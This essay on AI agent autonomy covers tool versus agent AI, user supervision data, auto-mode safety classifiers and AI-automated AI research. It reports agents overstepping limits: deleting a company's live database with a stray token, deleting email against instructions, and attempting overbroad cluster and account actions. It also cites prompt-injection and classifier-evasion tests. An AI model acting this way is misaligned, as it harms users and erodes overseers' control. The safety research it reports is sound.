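Some writers on AI risk once hoped to avoid the problem by building systems that only give advice. Years before his essay on AI populations, Karnofsky proposed "tool" AI modeled on Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that such tools would lose out to systems that act, because people want directions only as a means of reaching their destination. Gwern added that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program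 can at most double their speed, so a rival with no overseer wins the trade.

Gwern's best example comes from "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its next experiment, or look up the data it lacks, learns more than one limited to what people give it. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it should never do worse than an adviser. Gwern acknowledged that this holds only once the agent has learned when not to act, and the argument is weaker because mistakes made while learning can cause large losses. He conceded that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or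 even stop the adoption of agents, but he expected the commercial pressure to persist.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that customers buy services, such as a translation, a car journey or a spacecraft design, and that no single service requires every ability an AI could have. A company could therefore sell a full range of services using many systems, each with a limited task and limited resources. Some of those systems would be agents, but Drexler argued that no one had a compelling practical reason to build the kind that worried people most, a general agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals.

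Drexler also questioned whether oversight has to be slow. People delay the work when they take part in it, but they can also set its objectives and judge the results, or watch from outside and step in when something looks wrong. In terms of Amdahl's law, only taking part has to count toward h. He made this argument about basic AI research and said that applications in the outside world raise different concerns. For those, he separated fast "tactical" decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, from strategic ones. He expected competition to push tactical decisions to machines. But strategy usually allows time to think, and a system good enough to make an excellent decision could instead offer a person several excellent options. He thought senior people would keep authority over strategy, because handing over increasingly high-level decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking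 benefits.

Gwern and Drexler disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A coding agent that fixes a fault without asking and then stops is an agent in Gwern's sense and a bounded service in Drexler's. They mainly disagree about whether those bounds will last. Gwern expects competition to keep loosening them, while Drexler expects them to hold wherever the stakes are high and the decision can wait.

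As Gwern predicted, products have moved from advice to action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates agents on a five-level scale, from level 1, where the user makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3. Agents that operate a web browser are at levels 4 and 5, and two of them, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, don't let the user take part once a task is running. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes the trend to ordinary business sense, since users want agents.

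Drexler's account fits how people use these products better than how companies build them. Most sessions have a limited task and an end. But he expected developers to assemble services from specialised parts, whereas Anthropic sells the same general models for writing code, analysing data and drafting documents. Instructions and permissions are therefore the main limits on a coding agent, because its model can do much more than code.

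### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the most detailed public figures on how people supervise agents. It draws on whole sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that thousands of customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the data instead of reading the sessions themselves.

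For Claude Code, they measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and that figure barely changed, but the longest turns grew longer. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026.

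Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time. But the rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. The researchers take this as a sign that users were growing more trusting and more ambitious, and that the models could already handle more independence than users gave them, a gap they call a "deployment overhang". The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

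People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that they still left more than 90% of turns alone. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may instead be interrupting more because they take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The comparison covers only accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

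People supervised customers' own agents least on the most complex tasks. They had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Users can approve few of an agent's actions and still decide what the work is for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them as planning (what to do and what counts as finished) or execution (what code to write and which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

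That split looks much like Drexler's, with people keeping the strategy and handing over the tactics. Experts also got more out of the agent, with one instruction setting off twelve actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice. But the study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use, so people probably make a smaller share of the decisions across all agent work. The study also counts decisions without weighing their consequences, so running a command that deletes a database counts the same as any other execution decision.

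### What an agent can reach

An agent that a programmer starts on her own computer normally runs under her account, so it can open the files she can open and use any passwords or access tokens stored in them. Approval prompts make the agent ask before using this access, but they don't reduce it. If she switches the prompts off, the agent can do anything her account allows without asking.

Many users had let agents act without asking before any developer did it for them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Few of them allowed every command, but 43% of users had rules that allowed, for example, any Python program. Such a rule permits nearly everything, since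 a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

In April 2026, a coding agent used inherited access to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, the company's founder had given the agent, Cursor running on Claude, a routine job in a test environment. The agent found that its credentials didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a way to do so and used an access token that someone had left in an unrelated file, though nobody had meant to let the agent delete customer data. The volume held the live database, and the backups were lost too.

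Telling an agent to wait is a weaker safeguard than restricting its access. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest deletions but not make them. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent apparently lost her instruction when it compressed her very large inbox to fit its working memory, and it began deleting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. If she had given it read-only access, it couldn't have deleted anything even after losing the instruction. The article also reports a test by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs. The rate in everyday use may be quite different, but the test suggests that Yue was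 not just unlucky.

### Replacing the person who clicks yes

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. An automated classifier now reviews each action in place of the user, letting safe actions through and blocking those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

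Anthropic's main argument was that people had stopped reading the prompts, since they approved 97% of them. To test the effect on safety, the company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and, once per session, replaced the text of a prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers also got worse with repetition, catching about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts.

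The testers had no code of their own at risk, and someone guarding a real company's database might check more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results, because agents that run for longer use more of what it sells. Its data from real use are consistent with the test results, though. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between them could explain part of that gap. Such differences could also partly explain why business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

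The tests are good evidence that routine approvals give little protection, but weaker evidence about an agent trying to get past the check, because the dangerous commands in the test were obvious. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to fool the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Two near misses at Anthropic, both stopped by a classifier, show how much access its internal agents have. One agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Another needed only to read billing records but tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

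### Review becomes the slow step

Even when an agent works without asking for approval, somebody usually has to read the finished code before it goes into a product. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that by March, output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and review had become a bottleneck, with many changes getting "skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* connects the problem with Amdahl's law, which holds that the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude had written most of it. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours to read it all with the same care.

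Anthropic responded by having agents review the code as well. The share of code changes that received substantive comments then rose from 16% to 54%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs*. Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Commercial pressure led the company to shift much of the checking from people to software that runs as fast as the agents writing the code.

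### Reasons to hold back

Giving an agent less freedom can also be good business. PocketOS was still restoring service to its customers thirty hours after the deletion, and an outage like that can easily cost a small firm more than it saved by letting the agent run commands without approval.

Strangers can also attack agents that read web pages or email by hiding instructions in the text. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to compare its coding agents with OpenAI's, found that such attacks succeeded 19% of the time against an OpenAI model running with full access and about 6% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards, so the comparison was soon out of date, but the gap between OpenAI's two modes shows that unrestricted access can make an agent more vulnerable.

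When an agent does damage, the firm that deployed it may have to pay. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who wrote an agent's instructions and gave it authority. Ferguson's stance is not a court ruling, but it should raise the share of damage to outsiders that firms expect to pay for. In the earlier example, a share of nearly 30% was enough to make a harmful copy unprofitable.

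Some customers have restricted their AI agents without withdrawing them. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) cites banking and industry sources who said in November that banks were adding controls to their own agents. Two months earlier, Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) had described firms limiting autonomy for the same reason. Cawley's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (2026) reports that these firms said the incidents affected their business or customers. That figure apparently comes from a survey by Dataiku, which sells AI software, and "gone rogue" could mean anything from a misdirected email to a lost database, so it is better evidence of how worried firms are than of how much harm agents have done.

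Banks also need records that will satisfy an auditor. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if human approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than the firm's policy specifies. It proposes that firms record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and that firms plant harmless mistakes to see whether reviewers notice. By that standard, Claude Code with manual approvals was already more autonomous than its settings indicated.

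Developers give large customers more control. Anthropic initially left auto mode off by default on its Enterprise plan so that administrators could review the change, and administrators can also disable it entirely. But strict rules can backfire. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

### Where autonomy pays

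Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of when an approval is worth its cost. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reading a prompt takes an $80-an-hour engineer a little over 20 seconds, which costs 50 cents, and that one command in 10,000 would do serious harm. If the engineer catches 13.6% of the harmful commands, as the testers did, the prompts pay for themselves only when a harmful command would do more than about $37,000 of damage on average. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, the testers caught only 6 that the classifier had missed, so if the classifier has already checked each command, the break-even point rises to about $880,000.

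Hardly any command in everyday programming could do that much damage, so a firm has little financial reason to pay someone to approve every command. Paying for approval makes more sense if requests are rare and concern things that matter. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

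Autonomy is most profitable for long jobs made up of many small steps, where mistakes are easy to undo and a computer can test the result. Software fits that description unusually well, which helps explain why it accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, while no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Paying out money, deleting live data and publishing confidential files are poor fits, however capable the agent, because they are hard to undo. In law, medicine and finance, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, so a firm that drops approvals may only be delaying the expense of checking. AI developers have plenty of suitable work of their own, because a computer can score many of their experiments.

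## Why do developers hand AI research to AI systems, and how much have they handed over?

If an agent finds a cheaper way to train models, an AI developer gets a better next model, and copies of that model can look for further improvements. Other businesses benefit from the work their agents do, such as a well-drafted contract at a law firm, but they get better models only when their supplier releases them.

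The return can be much larger than what a customer pays. Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing. If an agent found a change that made a tenth of that computing 1% more efficient, the company would save about $10 million a quarter. At the $10 price in the earlier example, it would have to sell a million sessions to take in as much. So a developer can afford to run many research copies that find nothing.

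Developers have an incentive to use AI for research even if improvements don't come faster and faster. Suppose a new model lets a research team work 1.5 times as fast, but the next improvement takes 1.2 times as much work because the team has already found the easier ones. If the last improvement took 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 9.6 months, and the one after that, if both ratios hold, takes about 7.7. If the model instead makes the team 1.2 times as fast and the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work, the gaps lengthen to 15 months and then almost 19. The developer should still use the model in that case, because without it the next improvement would take 18 months instead of 15.

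### New models go to work inside first

Developers often use a new model for their own research before they release it, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Staff can start using a model without most of the pricing, customer support and protection against misuse that a public release needs. They also know the model well enough to give it suitable tasks. Competitors can't use the model while it stays internal, and Toner and colleagues note that a firm that relies on automated research for its lead may hold its best model back for longer.

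Developers use some of this work directly to train the next model. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to make around a thousand new training environments, which are practice tasks that future models learn from. He could not have made nearly as many himself.

Research also requires unusually broad permissions. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days a person would normally need. Without access to the live cluster, an agent could have offered advice, but someone else would have had to test it. The tasks on which agents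 save researchers the most time therefore tend to involve access to the training code and the machines that run it. A misaligned agent could also do the most to shape its successors with that access. Several people at the CSET workshop raised that possibility, though Toner and colleagues call it more speculative than the loss of human understanding.

### What OpenAI has counted

In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

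By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the ratio at 24.8 agent-hours per human workday. That is roughly one agent running nonstop for each member of the research staff. The total includes *subagents*, the helpers that an agent starts for part of its task.

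Running time measures effort, not results. An agent that spends six hours on a wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that spends them on the right approach, and an agent that splits its work among five subagents can add more than one that does the same work alone. OpenAI also uses the 3.1 figure in an article about what its products make affordable for businesses, so the figure is partly advertising.

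The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000. At the $80 an hour assumed earlier, an engineer costs $640 for an eight-hour day, so the median researcher's inference is worth about as much as a second engineer's pay. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. OpenAI values these tokens at the prices it charges customers, which is roughly what it gives up by not selling them while chips are short. A firm that gives one employee thousands of dollars' worth of sellable inference every day must expect a good deal in return.

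"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. They mostly delegate coding, technical help and monitoring of training runs. OpenAI classified its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on, through building and running experiments, to communicating the findings. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. Some of the report's better evidence comes from the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

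People still intervene often. Over the previous six months, they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI agent classified which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI included only those whose outcome it could establish, which probably favours well-defined problems over vague ones. The figure also counts a task the same whether a researcher corrected the agent once or twenty times.

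### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic published its own figures the same month. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their compute. About 30,000 agents were running inside Anthropic at once. AI led 26% of the research work the company measured, and none of that work was fully autonomous.

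People led, or shared the lead in, the remaining 74%. These percentages come from a scale that grades work by AI's role in it. At the lower levels, people lead with varying amounts of help from AI. At the higher levels, AI leads and people keep a smaller role, such as setting the goal or judging the result. At full autonomy, people have no role. The scale is more informative than the share of code written by AI, because a person can lead a project without writing any code. But it depends on dividing research neatly into pieces, and the people who set a project's direction may contribute most of its value while doing only a few of those pieces.

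About 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety. One of the main arguments for automating research, made by OpenAI, is that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. That is true, but somebody has to assign it to safety and give it chips. If AI makes every kind of research five times as productive and safety's share stays at 6%, safety research grows fivefold, but so does the research it is supposed to keep up with. The share is an imperfect measure of priorities because some safety work, such as reading logs or designing tests, needs little compute. It also depends on what a company counts as safety, and it leaves out staff.

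Both companies chose what to measure and did the counting themselves. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check such figures. It also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together, which suggests that it would choose a different allocation under less pressure.

### Nine agents and a scored problem

The most striking example of a company delegating research to AI is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. The AI worked on a safety problem: whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems smarter than they are.

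Anthropic measured success between two fixed points. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was the share of that gap which a method recovered:

(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours, for about $18,000 of compute. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the humans would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

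The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but they used 800 hours, ten times the roughly 80 hours two people work in a normal week. At $80 an hour, those two people would cost $6,400, so the agents weren't cheap by comparison, although specialists in this field surely earn more than $80 an hour. The company gained the ability to buy 800 hours of research at short notice and have the answer within days. Getting that many hours from people in one week would have meant hiring eighteen more specialists for just that week, which the company could not have done.

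Anthropic acknowledges that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". The second caveat is more serious, because agents given a fixed score and hundreds of hours may find methods that suit the test better than the real problem. Zhang's system similarly found trading strategies that did well until they were tried on the data held back for the final check. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can search for an answer once someone has defined what counts as one. Many problems in AI research can be defined this way, but a developer still has to find them.

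### Is the research going any faster?

METR tried to measure the output of research, rather than inputs such as agent-hours and dollars, and had more access to a developer's internal data than outsiders usually get. Its evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time posts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed around 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the evaluators used mostly to analyse data.

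METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

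A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI was responsible. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has exactly doubled and the causes add up, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. A new idea had already sped up progress once before. Epoch AI found that the pace of progress on its index nearly doubled around April 2024, when developers began building "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's baseline begins at almost the same point, so the acceleration it found comes on top of the earlier one.

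Readers can't check the attribution to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is believable and, if true, means the evidence contains methods worth copying. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and the public has to rely on METR's judgement of which was best.

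Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.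 Its amended filing of November 10 said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2022 story about Magma, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out the required speed-up in two steps.

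Developers can improve a model by training it with more compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Total yearly progress is the sum of the two contributions. Suppose each had been contributing one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute keeps its old pace, better methods would have to contribute three units, three times as much as before. If methods had already been contributing twice as much as compute, doubling the total would require them to contribute 2.5 times as much as before.

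The second step concerns how researchers find better methods. They need ideas, and they need chips to test them on. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute).

A firm that wants to make discoveries three times as fast with the same chips needs nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because a team that has been moving quickly for months has already used up the easier ideas. She means that each researcher would experience ten working days for every calendar day, not that the firm would have ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way.

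Other estimates of the productivity gain needed to double progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, which Redwood's author interprets as a gain of about 40-fold. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now informally put their gain at about 12-fold. If that number and METR's doubling are about right, 40-fold was much too high, and Anthropic was closer to its threshold than its own reasoning had implied.

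But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. When Anthropic polled 130 research employees in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI, but Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. So Cotra's match between 10 and 12 is encouraging for her model but doesn't confirm it.

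### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

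The company had adopted agents quickly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites the Argon safety report's finding that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. Between April and September, the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% to 91%. If writing code had been the bottleneck in Google's research, the index should have bent upwards. But about 88% of the changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, so AI may have freed up less of people's time than its share of the code suggests.

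Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, told the Financial Times in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

Part of the conflict is about definitions. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu was talking about systems that help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and fix bugs, and that he didn't claim the loop runs without people. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster gains in ability, since a company can spread one advance over four releases.

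Both statements could be true of the same laboratory. If improvements get harder to find each year, keeping a steady pace takes more and more work, and AI could be supplying the extra. Google's progress would then look steady even as it depended more on AI. On the narrower question of whether research has accelerated, the October report deserves more weight than the interview because only the report is based on a measurement. Anthropic and Google may also be in different positions. Their indexes differ, and no outside evaluator has published a comparable study of Google.

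### Chips, judgement and time

Limited compute restricts how much more research developers can hand over to AI systems. Spending can ease this limit more directly than the others, though not quickly. In Cotra's model, ten times the research labour on the same experiment chips yields about 3.2 times the discoveries, and a hundred times the labour yields ten times the discoveries. AI agents worsen the shortage because they use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink, and little of its hardware sits idle. When security restrictions in August cut its Astra model's share of certain training work by 59.2% in a week, researchers quickly moved other models onto the chips and made up about 85% of the drop.

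Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training is unlikely to speed up that much.

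Models are less reliable at choosing what to try next. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real sessions where a colleague had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the colleague's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments the person had chosen well, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's day were split evenly between good and bad choices, Mythos Preview would do better about 42% of the time, which makes it useful for a second opinion but poorly suited to directing research. Models have improved quickly, though. The best model of November 2025 scored 51% on the first set.

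Anthropic responds to doubts about AI systems' judgement by arguing that great ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a few people with good judgement can direct a very large amount of work by agents. The company also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. This somewhat supports the doubters, because someone still has to choose which ones to pursue.

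The remaining limit is people's time, which restricts the number of agents less than the intervention figures might suggest. If a six-hour task needs one ten-minute correction, a single researcher could in principle keep 36 agents going. If it needs ten such corrections, the number falls to between three and four, close to the average of about three agents that OpenAI's research staff ran during a working day. Small gains in reliability can therefore greatly increase the number of copies each person can run, provided that another person or system checks the finished work.

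### Why the figures don't settle the argument

Toner and colleagues found that experts at the CSET workshop disagreed more about what would happen next than about what AI was already doing. Some expected AI to take over a growing share of research, overcoming each obstacle in turn, until progress exploded. In a variation on this scenario, research becomes more and more automated but capabilities still level off, because each advance does too little to help produce the next. Others applied Amdahl's law and expected the tasks that AI can't do to limit overall progress. In the report's "expanding pie" model, progress may be very rapid, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

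Both camps can explain away evidence against their view. People who expect an explosion see an obstacle as a problem that better tools will soon remove. Sceptics see fast automation as a sign that developers have begun with the tasks that are easiest to describe and score, and that progress will soon stall. Both can interpret the findings of autumn 2026 in the same way. A sceptic can point out that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and a believer can point out that Google's report came just before its run of releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is real evidence against an imminent stall at Anthropic. But according to the workshop report, it is hard to tell a bottleneck that doesn't exist from one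 that hasn't yet begun to matter.

Better benchmarks may not help for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The workshop's participants proposed watching how companies spend their money. For example, they suggested comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by people with the compute used for those designed mainly by AI. A developer can run 30,000 agents and still have people decide what the expensive chips are for, in which case the agents use compute but don't direct it.

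## Does competition make developers accept risks they would otherwise refuse?

A developer with no rivals would still run many agents. The copy in the earlier example would earn its firm $13 a task even without competitors. A monopolist would also drop approval steps that catch few problems and use its best model for research.

Competition makes it more expensive to delay a release for safety. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new model will earn a firm $12 billion over its life, and that a safety check would delay its release by a month. A monopolist would still earn the $12 billion, but a month later, which costs it about $120 million at an interest rate of 1% a month. A firm with a close rival might permanently lose a quarter of its customers, which would cost it $3 billion. If the check has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would cost the firm $10 billion, it is worth $500 million,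 so the monopolist would run it but the firm with a rival would not.

The firm here accepts a risk it would refuse if it had no competitors. Harm to outsiders that the firm doesn't pay for is a separate problem, because a monopolist would ignore it too.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this penalty. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's s. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

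A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

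Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, both teams know this, and e = 1. If both choose complete safety, A wins by 0.5 to 0.2 and B gets nothing. But B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, with almost a 70% chance of avoiding disaster. A would then cut its own safety to get back in front, and B would cut again. The cutting stops when A's safety reaches 0.3, and A wins with a 70% chance of disaster. B could match A's score at that point only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain.

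With any other level of enmity, B keeps undercutting for as long as it would get more from winning than from A's victory. If A's safety is s, B can win with a safety of s minus A's lead, while A's victory is worth s × (1 − e) to B. The two are equal when

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. At e = 0.5, A can afford a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At e = 0.3 or less, A takes every precaution and still wins.

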